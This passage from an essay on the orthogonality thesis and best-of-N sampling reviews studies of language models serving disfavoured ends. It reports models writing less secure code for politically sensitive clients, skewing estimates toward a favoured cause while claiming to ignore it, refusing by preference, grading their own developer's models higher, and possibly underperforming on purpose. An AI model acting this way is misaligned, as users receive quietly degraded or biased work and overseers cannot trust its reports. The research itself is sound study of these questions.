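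Both reasons would weaken if reinforcement learning came to dominate training, or if developers trained models on tasks that no person has ever done, such as running hundreds of factories directly from sensor readings. Marks and colleagues noticed no decline in the theory's usefulness during 2025, when post-training expanded greatly. They are unsure whether that will last, and their impression doesn't cover models released since February 2026. In one study they cite, fewer than 1% of the features in a post-trained model were new, but they warn that current methods may find inherited features more easily than new ones.

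If the network had an aim that belonged to none of its characters, that aim could influence every sample and would severely limit what a scorer could do. Suppose the helper, the flatterer and the manipulator all left out the same awkward fact about the business plan. No scorer could recover the fact by choosing among their replies, and replacing the scorer would only change which character answered the user.

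## Does a model work equally well for ends it disfavours?

A scorer can pick only from the work a generator proposes, so the quality of that work matters as well as how often the generator produces it. A model asked to serve an end it disfavours, meaning one it ranks low or often refuses to serve, may refuse, do worse work, or work as well as usual. Refusals are easy to spot, and a developer can usually get past them by drawing more samples. Worse work is harder to deal with, because a scorer that doesn't measure the missing quality will accept it. To tell these cases apart, an experiment has to hold the task fixed, change only whom or what it serves, and count refusals separately.

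### Less secure code for some clients

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes one such experiment. CrowdStrike sells cybersecurity products, so it has a commercial interest in finding such flaws. It gave 50 programming tasks to DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The prompts named different clients and places that were irrelevant to the code, and another language model judged how vulnerable each program was.

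CrowdStrike reports that 19% of DeepSeek-R1's programs were vulnerable when the prompt mentioned no politically sensitive topics, compared with 27.2% when it mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. The code was also significantly less secure after mentions of the Uyghurs or of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, while Western models almost always complied. In some of these refusals, DeepSeek-R1 planned the program in detail in its written reasoning before declining in its final answer.

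The evidence for refusals is clearer than the evidence for worse code. Each combination of details had 250 answers, so the Tibet figure means 68 vulnerable programs, compared with about 48 at baseline. A gap that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time in a single comparison, but CrowdStrike tested 120 variations on the plain prompt, so some gaps that large would be expected by chance. The finding for Tibet in general is stronger if it pools many variations. The judge agreed with a human about whether code was vulnerable in 91% of 85 sampled answers, but a program can reveal who the client is, so bias in the judge may have affected its scores.

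CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training to comply with Chinese law, which requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", taught the model to associate certain names with bad things, and that this association made its code less secure, a form of emergent misalignment. Unfamiliarity could also explain the result, since the training text probably contains little code for Tibetan control systems. The other places in the prompts were the United States, Hong Kong, Taiwan and the South China Sea, so the test lacked a useful control, a remote but uncontroversial place such as Bhutan. In a follow-up, an app for a Uyghur group had much worse flaws than a website for a football fan club, but football clubs are also far more common in training text.

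If the reported rates are right, a scorer that recognises secure code could easily make up the difference. Two drafts would include at least one secure program 96% of the time at baseline and 93% in the Tibet case. A scorer that checks only whether the program runs would pass the less secure code on to the client.

### One set of questions, 72 beneficiaries

The closest thing to a matched test is *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers asked five frontier models to choose between pairs of 72 possible donation recipients, and ranked the recipients for each model. They then gave the models yes-or-no questions about short passages from the BoolQ benchmark, telling them in the prompt that the user was in a competition and would donate the prize to one of the 72. They used the same questions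 for every recipient and marked the answers against a key. To keep refusals out of the results, they had the models begin with a statement of compliance and retried when that failed.

Two models were slightly more accurate when a recipient they preferred stood to benefit, one showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no significant relationship. Even in the model with the strongest correlation, accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least-preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most-preferred. The questions were the same for every recipient, so difficulty can't explain the gap, but the models may also be more familiar with the recipients they prefer.

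Preferences had a much clearer effect on refusals. When the researchers asked for donation advice without the opening statement, all five models refused more often if the choice involved recipients they ranked low. On BoolQ, one model refused more often for recipients it ranked low, while another did so for those it ranked high.

The researchers also tried longer tasks, using 53 problems from GAIA, a test of general assistants, and 16 hacking challenges from Cybench. They found no significant difference in performance between tasks done for each model's five favourite recipients and those done for its five least favourite. These tests were small, and by a rough calculation they could easily have missed gaps of up to 5 percentage points on GAIA and 10 on Cybench.

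Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may outweigh their preferences when the task is to help a user. Alternatively, the preferences may be shallow associations that produce consistent rankings but have little other effect. Under the first explanation, effects could be larger in models with less of that training.

### Writing for a good cause or a bad one

An essay leaves more room for careless work than a yes-or-no question does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translate from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and stated what a sponsor would fund if the model's entry won. Three other language models compared the entries without knowing about the sponsor. The table leaves out ties.

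| Comparison | Share won by the first entry |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high, against one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Added plea for maximum effort, against no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause, against no cause | 40.5% |

The models' rankings made no detectable difference to quality. The judges could detect differences, since the plea for effort had a large effect. But most of the low-ranked outcomes weren't bad. Three of the four sets were about saving lives, so a low-ranked outcome might be saving one cockroach and a high-ranked one saving 60 people. The fourth set was political policies, and most of the models ranked a total ban on abortion among their three least preferred. Even in that set, larger gaps in preference didn't lead to significantly larger gaps in quality.

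Harmful causes lowered the quality of the writing, even after the researchers removed refusals. The effect was largest for grant abstracts, where the entry for the harmful cause won only 29.9% of the time. Scarce training data is an unlikely explanation, because the topic was the same in both prompts and the models had instructions not to mention the sponsor. However, the comparison prompt had no sponsor, so the two prompts differed in more than the harm. The refusal filters may also have missed some half-hearted answers that were close to refusals. Lower scores alone don't show that the models underperformed deliberately, although models can do so when told to.

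Best-of-N sampling could make up for this loss with two or three drafts if the scorer shared the judges' standards. If quality follows a bell curve with the same spread for both causes, a 40.5% win rate corresponds to a gap of about 0.34 standard deviations, and picking the better of two drafts gains 0.56 on average. For grant abstracts, the gap is about 0.75, and picking the best of three drafts gains 0.85. Leaving out ties probably exaggerates both gaps.

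### Estimates and effort

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein et al., 2026) gives clear evidence that a purpose can change a model's answer. Models estimated quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and the user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. The prompt asked for the most accurate figure, but most models gave different estimates when the two causes were swapped. In one example, the good cause would get the money if the estimate was below 40 million. A summary of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning shows that it started at 54 million and revised downwards several times until it reached 36 million, while stating that it was ignoring the bet.

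Both versions contain the same question and the same causes, so neither difficulty nor unfamiliar subject matter can explain the shift. The shift is a bias in the answer and doesn't necessarily reflect a loss of skill. Sampling can't fix this bias, because if most of the estimates err in the same direction, their median will too, and a scorer without the true number can't pick out the accurate ones.

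The same researchers measured effort by asking models to send a small amount of bitcoin with a tool that always failed, then counting each model's attempts, excluding refusals. The correlation between the number of attempts and how much the model said it liked the recipient was 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With at most 17 recipients per model, the lowest correlation could easily be due to chance. More attempts also don't always mean better work. In one run, Claude tried three times, then reported the problem and asked the user what to do, which many users would prefer to more attempts.

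Betley and colleagues also found a bias that would matter when a language model is the scorer. They asked coding agents to grade a file of answers that a single model had written, but labelled the answers as coming from different models. Anthropic's agent gave higher grades to answers labelled as an old Claude model's than to those labelled as OpenAI's GPT-4o's. OpenAI's agent did the reverse on one of two datasets. A general difference in how familiar the names are can't easily explain this reversal.

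### Arguing for a position the model doesn't hold

Debates test whether a model argues as well for a view it rejects as for one it holds. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, recorded the views of four models on 145 moral dilemmas and contested questions, keeping only those on which the models answered consistently. The models then debated one another, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. All four won more often when they defended the position they had chosen beforehand.

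The judge's own opinions could explain this result. The judge tended to pick the same side regardless of which models were debating, with average agreement of 78% to 86% depending on the format. If the judge and the debaters learned similar views in training, a debater that argues for its own view is usually also arguing for the judge's. Some positions are also easier to defend than others. A better comparison would have two models that disagree defend the same position, and would allow for any difference in their general skill.

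When GPT-5 compared single arguments by the same model, it rated those against the model's own view as clearer and more relevant than those for it. Carro and colleagues suggest an analogy with people, whose lies are often more elaborate than their honest statements, though they doubt how well it applies to AI. The models also attacked their opponents more when arguing against their own views, which may have made those arguments look sharper. On this evidence, it isn't clear that models argue worse for positions they reject.

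The shortfall is clearer when a model has to express bad values than when it has to argue for a conclusion. In *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), three models answered questions as people with antisocial, selfish attitudes who tolerate harm to others. Their answers moved towards those of the human comparison group but never became less benevolent than that group's, as they should have for such characters. Although the models complied, their answers would have been of little use to a novelist or social scientist who needed a convincing villain. The disfavoured values are part of the product in this task, so a scorer can't separate the skill from the values by hiding the purpose.

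### Lower accuracy without any dislike

The quality of a model's answers can drop for reasons that don't involve preferences. In *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer as various people. On a broad multiple-choice exam, a small open model did best as an expert in the question's subject, worse as an expert in a related subject, and worse still as an expert in an unrelated one. ChatGPT also described types of car, and an image classifier used the descriptions to identify photographs. The classifier was right about 4% of the time when ChatGPT wrote as a two-year-old and 54.9% when it wrote as a 20-year-old.

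Later studies have cast doubt on the benefit of expert roles. *Prompting Science Report 4* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) found that expert roles don't reliably improve accuracy on hard academic questions, and *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reports that they lowered accuracy in all four subject areas of the exam Salewski and colleagues had used. Roles with little knowledge, such as a toddler, still often reduce accuracy.

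ChatGPT was writing what a two-year-old might plausibly say, which doesn't suggest that it dislikes two-year-olds. In CrowdStrike's tests, the model could similarly write worse code for some clients if it associates them with amateur programmers. This would still violate equal quality, but it wouldn't show that the model's competence depends on its preferences about the ends it serves.

### A test that could separate the explanations

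None of these experiments settles whether models work equally well for ends they disfavour. The experiments with automatic marking mostly tested mild preferences, while those that tested strongly disfavoured ends relied on other language models as judges or lacked a proper control.

A better experiment could ask a model to write the login system for a website. In one prompt the client would be an invented charity that houses refugees, and in the other an invented group that campaigns to expel them. Both prompts would give the same specification, and a program would score each system by the share of several hundred standard attacks it blocks. Swapping the two names in half of the prompts would cancel any effect of the names.

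Testers could add a third client that is unusual but inoffensive, such as a society of bell-ringers. If the model's code for this client were as weak as its code for the campaigners, unfamiliarity would be the likely cause. Testers could also state that a respected software firm is writing the code for all three clients. If the gap then closed, the model had probably been imitating the programmers each client would be likely to have. Running the prompts on a base model too would show whether post-training had created the gap.

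Testers should compare whole distributions of scores, because averages can hide what matters most to a scorer. Suppose scores follow a bell curve:

| Client | Average score | Standard deviation | Expected best of 16 | Samples needed to match the favoured client's best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured | 60 | 10 | 77.7 | 16 |
| Disfavoured, slightly worse work | 57 | 10 | 74.7 | 32 |
| Disfavoured, same average but less varied work | 60 | 5 | 68.8 | about 3,000 |

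Comparing averages would reveal the problem in the second row but miss the far more serious one in the third. Refusals can also look like a loss of quality. A model that refused half the time but otherwise worked equally well would need about 32 samples to match the favoured client's result, the same number as in the second row.

The experiment would have to be large. If about 80% of the systems pass a given standard, measuring the difference between two clients to within one percentage point takes roughly 12,000 answers per client. The experiment would also have to be believable. In the forum discussion *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a reader objects that the stakes in one essay-writing experiment may have been too low to motivate a model, and the reply is that higher stakes are hard to make realistic without hinting at the behaviour the researchers are looking for. An ordinary request for a login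 system that mentions the client in passing would reveal less about the purpose of the experiment than a competition whose prize saves lives.

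## Do generator-plus-scorer systems support the orthogonality thesis?

A generator that serves some ends less often or less well than others is an imperfect example of the orthogonality thesis. How much this matters depends on what the example is meant to prove. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. A generator is competent at a wide range of tasks.
2. Its competence has no goal built into it.
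3. A scorer can express any goal.
4. So a system with this generator can serve any goal equally competently, given the right scorer.
5. So a high level of intelligence can go with any final goal.

A language model's sampling distribution is competent, at least in mathematics, code and many kinds of writing. The claim that it has no built-in goal is strictly false, since post-training made Claude Sonnet 4.5 predict the coin-toss outcomes that led to the tasks it preferred. But a defender can accept small leanings if a scorer can easily outweigh them.

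A scorer can express only goals that someone can turn into a score. Heylighen points out that a buyer who listed 24 criteria for a product would still not know how to score its elegance, or how much weight to give sustainability relative to safety. Counting paperclips is much simpler. Bostrom likewise thinks that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to build than one with human-like values. Scorers and generators therefore tend to have opposite weaknesses. A generator may rarely propose work that serves an alien goal, even if that goal is easy to score, while it constantly proposes work that serves ordinary human goals, which are harder to score.

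The step to equal competence is the weakest. Replacing the scorer doesn't change the generator's probabilities, and some safety-trained models needed thousands of samples to produce a harmful answer. But the conclusion in step 5 is much more limited, so it doesn't depend on this step.

### A separate agent for each goal, or one system for all of them

The orthogonality thesis and the claim about replaceable scorers differ in their logical form:

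- For every goal, there is a possible agent that is highly intelligent and pursues it.
- There is one highly intelligent system that can pursue any goal an engineer gives it.

The orthogonality thesis requires that some highly intelligent system could pursue each goal, but it can be a different system for each one. If a single highly intelligent generator could serve every scorer without loss, that would prove the thesis for its level of intelligence, which explains the appeal of the example. But if the generator fails with some scorers, the thesis could still be true, because other systems may succeed with them.

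Arbital gives AIXI-tl, a computable variant of the theoretical agent AIXI, as an example of a design that suits only some goals. It can pursue goals defined by its own sensory data, such as a reward signal, but adapting it to create large diamonds in the outside world would be difficult.

*Orthogonality is expensive*, by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, distinguishes orthogonality at runtime, which is the claim about one adaptable system, from orthogonality in design. Millidge explains that a planner whose world model and reward function are separate can take a new reward function without any other change, but planning afresh at every step takes a lot of computing. Engineers often train a policy instead, which maps situations directly to actions. The policy takes much less computing to run, but one trained for reward A may be very bad at earning reward B. A network trained only on reward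 may also never learn facts irrelevant to that reward, and changing the goal later can't recover them.

Suppose the owner of a chess program wants it to lose. If the program searches ahead, the owner can reverse the sign of its evaluation, and it will look for bad moves as thoroughly as it looked for good ones. A network that outputs good moves directly has no such sign to reverse. The owner could sample several moves and play the worst, but most would be good, and the network may never have learned which blunders lose fastest.

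A language model with a scorer lies between these two programs. The scorer is replaceable, like the planner's reward function, while the generator is a trained policy. However, the generator was trained to predict text by people with many different purposes, so it had to learn much that a network trained for a single reward would ignore. This flexibility required enormous amounts of data and computing. Millidge thinks the important question is how steep the trade-off between flexibility and efficiency is at a given level of ability.

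In the comments, one reader objected that the thesis is only that intelligence and goals *need not* be tied together, which can be true even if many actual systems tie them together. When another reader called orthogonality in design the core of the thesis, Millidge agreed that the runtime property needed a different name and suggested "well factoredness". The objection is correct, but it also makes replaceable scorers somewhat less appealing as support for the thesis. If the thesis doesn't require one system to switch goals easily, a system that does so is only one of many ways to support it.

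### Random text with a perfect scorer

One could defend the claim of equal competence by ignoring how much sampling it takes. With unlimited samples and no cut-off for unlikely tokens, the system eventually finds a text that serves the scorer's goal, whichever scorer it uses.

But a program that types characters at random has the same perfect reachability. Given a perfect scorer and unlimited time, it would produce excellent legal advice and proofs of hard theorems. All the competence in that system would be in the scorer. A generator contributes competence only if it reduces the amount of searching.

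If p is the probability that one sample from the generator serves an end, and r is the probability that one random text does, the saving in bits is

saving = log₂(p / r)

Each bit halves the expected number of samples. *The Famine of Forte* (Montañez, 2016) uses the same measure for search algorithms in general. Saving b bits is equivalent to searching at random in a space 2^b times smaller.

Suppose replies to the user who was panicking about a presentation are exactly 100 characters long and use only letters and spaces. There are then 27^100, or about 2^475, possible replies. Suppose also that one in 2^400 of these would satisfy the counselling service, which wants warmth, and that the same share would satisfy the firm that wants the user to cancel.

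| End | Random text succeeds | Generator succeeds | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm reply | 1 time in 2^400 | 1 time in 4 | 398 bits |
| Advice to cancel | 1 time in 2^400 | 1 time in 4,000 | 388 bits |

Both sides of the dispute can use these figures. The generator saves 97% as many bits for the disfavoured goal as for the favoured one, because spelling, grammar and knowledge of presentations help with both. Most of its competence therefore serves either goal. But each bit not saved doubles the search required, so the 3% difference means that finding advice to cancel takes a thousand times as much search.

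A related measure shows how much the scorer contributes. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who also edited Arbital's entry, proposed measuring how small a target a process hits among all possible outcomes. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* explains that this is the negative base-2 logarithm of the fraction of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Achieving the second best of eight outcomes scores −log₂(2/8), or 2 bits.

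On this measure, a reply that only just satisfies either scorer counts as 400 bits. The scorer determines the target, but the generator supplies nearly all the bits needed to reach it. It supplies 398 for the warm reply and 388 for advice to cancel, while selection supplies the remaining 2 and 12. The N-fold limit on best-of-N means that selection can supply at most log₂ N bits, or about 10 for a thousand samples.

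Equal sample count can be restated as equal savings on equally hard tasks. The 10-bit difference in the table violates this condition if the two replies are equally hard to write. If instead there were a thousand times fewer ways to advise cancelling, r would be 10 bits lower for that goal, and the generator would save 398 bits on both. The extra samples would then be needed because suitable replies are rarer, not because of a bias in the generator.

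Equally rare outputs can differ in how much computation they take to produce. The first 20 digits of π and a 20-digit prime factor of some large number are about equally rare among random 20-digit strings. A model may have memorised the digits of π, but finding the factor takes a long calculation.

### Why no generator is neutral between all conceivable goals

Suppose a goal can be any set of acceptable replies, however arbitrary. Then a generator can save equally on all goals of the same size only if it saves nothing on any of them. In the example, each possible reply belongs to one in 2^400 of the sets of the size given in the table. The generator's average chance of success over those sets is therefore exactly one in 2^400, whatever probabilities it gives to the replies. If it does better than that on some goals, it must do worse on others.

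Montañez proves the sharper result that at most one in 2^b goals of a given size can gain b bits or more. At most one in 2^398 can therefore gain as many bits as warmth does in the table. The theorem also covers algorithms that use feedback, provided that the count includes every possible kind of feedback, even misleading kinds. A generator with no bias would be the program that types at random. More generally, *The Futility of Bias-Free Learning and Search* (2019) concludes that learning algorithms without bias do no better on average than uniform random sampling.

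This doesn't rule out a useful kind of neutrality, because nearly all of these goals are lists of gibberish, and a typical one would take about 2 × 10^25 bits to specify. They are among the overly complex goals that Armstrong excludes, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe. Montañez also shows that an algorithm can do much better when its information depends on the target, as a prompt usually does. So a generator can be neutral only over a limited range of goals, and the dispute is about which range.

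Heylighen uses a similar argument against orthogonality itself. A chess game with about 30 possible moves per turn and 60 turns could go about 4 × 10^88 ways, far too many to examine. Real life offers many more possibilities, so he argues that an intelligent system needs values to pick out what is relevant. A system that judged every option only by its effect on one final goal would never finish.

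He is right that an intelligent system needs some way to ignore most options, but it doesn't follow that the same filter must favour good ends. In the table, 388 bits of filtering served both the counselling service and the firm that wanted the user to cancel. A generator with a scorer also avoids the problem he describes, because the generator discards most possibilities and the scorer examines only the samples. Program-search systems such as AlphaEvolve work this way and make progress on goals that consist of a single number.

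### Goals that people would plausibly have

Another reader of Millidge's post proposes a middle position, that large models trained on broad data have limited orthogonality. They are good at pursuing any goal that is plausible given their training text, and so any goal that people would plausibly have. The reader thinks this is most true before reinforcement learning on outcomes, and guesses that it partly survives such training.

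The range of goals would be wide. Armstrong lists saints, serial killers, firefighters and conceptual artists among the people whose motives an AI might share. He also notes that people pursue many more kinds of goals as means than as ends, since they will assemble cars, fill in forms or put sharks into tanks if someone pays them. Similarly, an engineer can write an excellent plan for a paperclip factory without caring about paperclips. Much of the competent work in a model's training text therefore serves ends that its writers didn't hold.

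A system can also pursue stranger goals by ordinary means. Bostrom argues that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal. Counting the grains of sand on Boracay would take surveying, statistics and probably fundraising, and people have written plenty about all three. A generator is more likely to struggle with a goal that changes how every step should be done, because it would have fewer examples to draw on.

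Heylighen denies orthogonality but partly agrees with this position. He observes that different prompts can lead a model to answers that seem to imply inconsistent values. He also argues that if someone asked a model to design a system for making as many paperclips as possible, there is zero probability that it would propose using human flesh, except perhaps if it had read discussions of Bostrom's thought experiment. Such proposals would plausibly be very rare in answer to an ordinary request, but he argues from examples and doesn't measure how rare they would be or how much a different prompt would change that.

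The experiments best support limited orthogonality as a claim about which goals a model can be made to serve. Training text gives some value systems more weight than others, and models playing antisocial people are too benevolent, so a model probably can't serve all human goals equally easily or equally well.

Further training can also change which goals a model is easy to align with. A third reader infers from Millidge's argument that a chat model should be easy to align with friendly conversation and hard to align with seeking power, and that the reverse should be true of an agent trained to win long games. If so, limited orthogonality describes base models better than it will describe agents that have learned mainly from rewards.

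### The obliqueness thesis

In *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024), Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that greater intelligence changes an agent's values without making all agents agree. Taylor rejects both the strong form of the orthogonality thesis and its opposite, "diagonality", the claim that final goals tend to converge to a single point as intelligence increases. In Taylor's view, agents don't divide neatly into beliefs that improve and goals that stay the same.

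Taylor takes strong orthogonality to imply that the computer program needed to specify an agent is roughly as long as the code for its intelligence plus the code for its goal. But a goal that reuses concepts the intelligence already contains needs less code of its own, so some combinations of intelligence and goal are more natural than others. For example, a short prompt can specify "an honest doctor" to a language model only because the model has already learned what honesty and doctors are.

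Intelligence can also change the concepts in which a goal is expressed. Evolution shaped human desires long before anyone knew modern physics, and it isn't obvious how to apply those desires to a world described as quantum fields. Taylor suspects that paperclips would be a similarly awkward category for a mind far more intelligent than ours, and doubts that an old goal can be satisfactorily translated into new concepts.

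A further argument is that behaviour alone doesn't show how much of a decision comes from beliefs and how much from values. Suppose one person puts the odds of rain at 1 to 4 and would lose 10 points by getting wet, while another puts the odds at 2 to 4 and would lose 5. If carrying an umbrella is a nuisance only on dry days, both will carry one whenever the nuisance is below 2.5 points, because doubling the odds offsets halving the loss.

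The tilted distribution works in the same way. If a developer doubles the generator's probability for one answer relative to the others and subtracts β·log 2 from that answer's score, the output distribution doesn't change. Someone who sees only the output therefore can't tell how much of a leaning comes from the generator and how much from the scorer, though the developer can, because the two are separate programs. In that sense the system does divide into parts, which Taylor doubts will be true of advanced agents, but the generator, which is supposed to contain only competence, has leanings of its own.

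The evidence from language models fits the oblique view quite well. Their leanings affect what they produce, so they are not fully orthogonal. But models of similar ability can have different leanings, as with "Love" and "Freedom", which counts against convergence, at least at current levels of intelligence. Taylor roughly guesses that the angle between intelligence and values is only 3 degrees, where 90 would mean complete independence, and one commenter guesses 60. Taylor admits it is unclear what the angle would measure, so neither guess can be tested yet.

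Taylor mainly criticises the strong form and also raises doubts about the weak form, but grants that agents like the paperclip maximiser seem possible. Another commenter argues that the weak form survives because, with the right training path, an arbitrarily intelligent agent should be able to have any coherent goal whose concepts closely match reality.

### What a fused generator would refute

The classical thesis would still have a strong defence even if future experiments showed that a generator's goals and competence are thoroughly fused, so that it serves some ends badly whatever scorer an engineer attaches. Armstrong argues that anyone who denies the thesis must believe there is some goal G that no efficient algorithm could have. They must therefore also believe that a human society that badly wanted to build such an algorithm would fail, even with huge resources and a million years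 to try.

Developers could probably build better generators for most goals that today's generators serve poorly. They could collect or write texts in which skilled people pursue the goal, then train a new generator on them. Tice and colleagues did something similar on a small scale with documents about well-behaved AI. Their experiment supports orthogonality in design more directly than replacing a scorer does.

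Arbital defends the strong form with a thought experiment in which aliens credibly offer people a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same practical questions, so it could be at least as good at answering them. Taylor replies that people's plans would depend on their beliefs about the aliens and about what counts as a paperclip, which would change as people became more intelligent. This casts doubt on whether the goal would stay fixed, but not on whether a very capable paperclip maker could exist.

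The consequences of finding a fused generator would depend on the claim:

| Claim | Effect of finding a fused generator |
|---|---|
| For any goal, a highly intelligent agent with that goal could exist | None, because another design might work |
| Pursuing a goal need be no harder than the goal itself makes it | False of this generator, but perhaps true of other designs |
| This generator can serve any goal equally well with the right scorer | Refuted |
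| More intelligent systems will have better values | No support, because the leanings may come from the training text |

Researchers would need evidence that every method of building a capable system for some goal must fail to challenge the first claim. Failures across very different designs and training texts would provide some evidence of this. If the same generator served the goal well after retraining, the failure would reflect only its earlier training.

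A fused generator would be better evidence about which systems people are likely to build. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that advocates slide from claiming that unfriendly AI is possible to claiming that it is likely. The leanings of actual generators are evidence about likelihood, because they affect which goals developers can easily instill with the methods they already use. That evidence could be reassuring if the goals that are easiest to instill were mostly humane.

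But if orthogonality fails, the goals that accompany intelligence may not be humane. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, accepts that almost any combination of goal and intelligence is logically possible. It argues that among agents that compete and improve themselves, those whose goals favour gaining intelligence and keeping options open will have an advantage. It predicts that if goals eventually converge, they will converge on the pursuit of intelligence itself, rather than on human morality or making paperclips. Developers who train generators mainly to win such competitions could likewise produce systems whose competence is inseparable from goals few people share.
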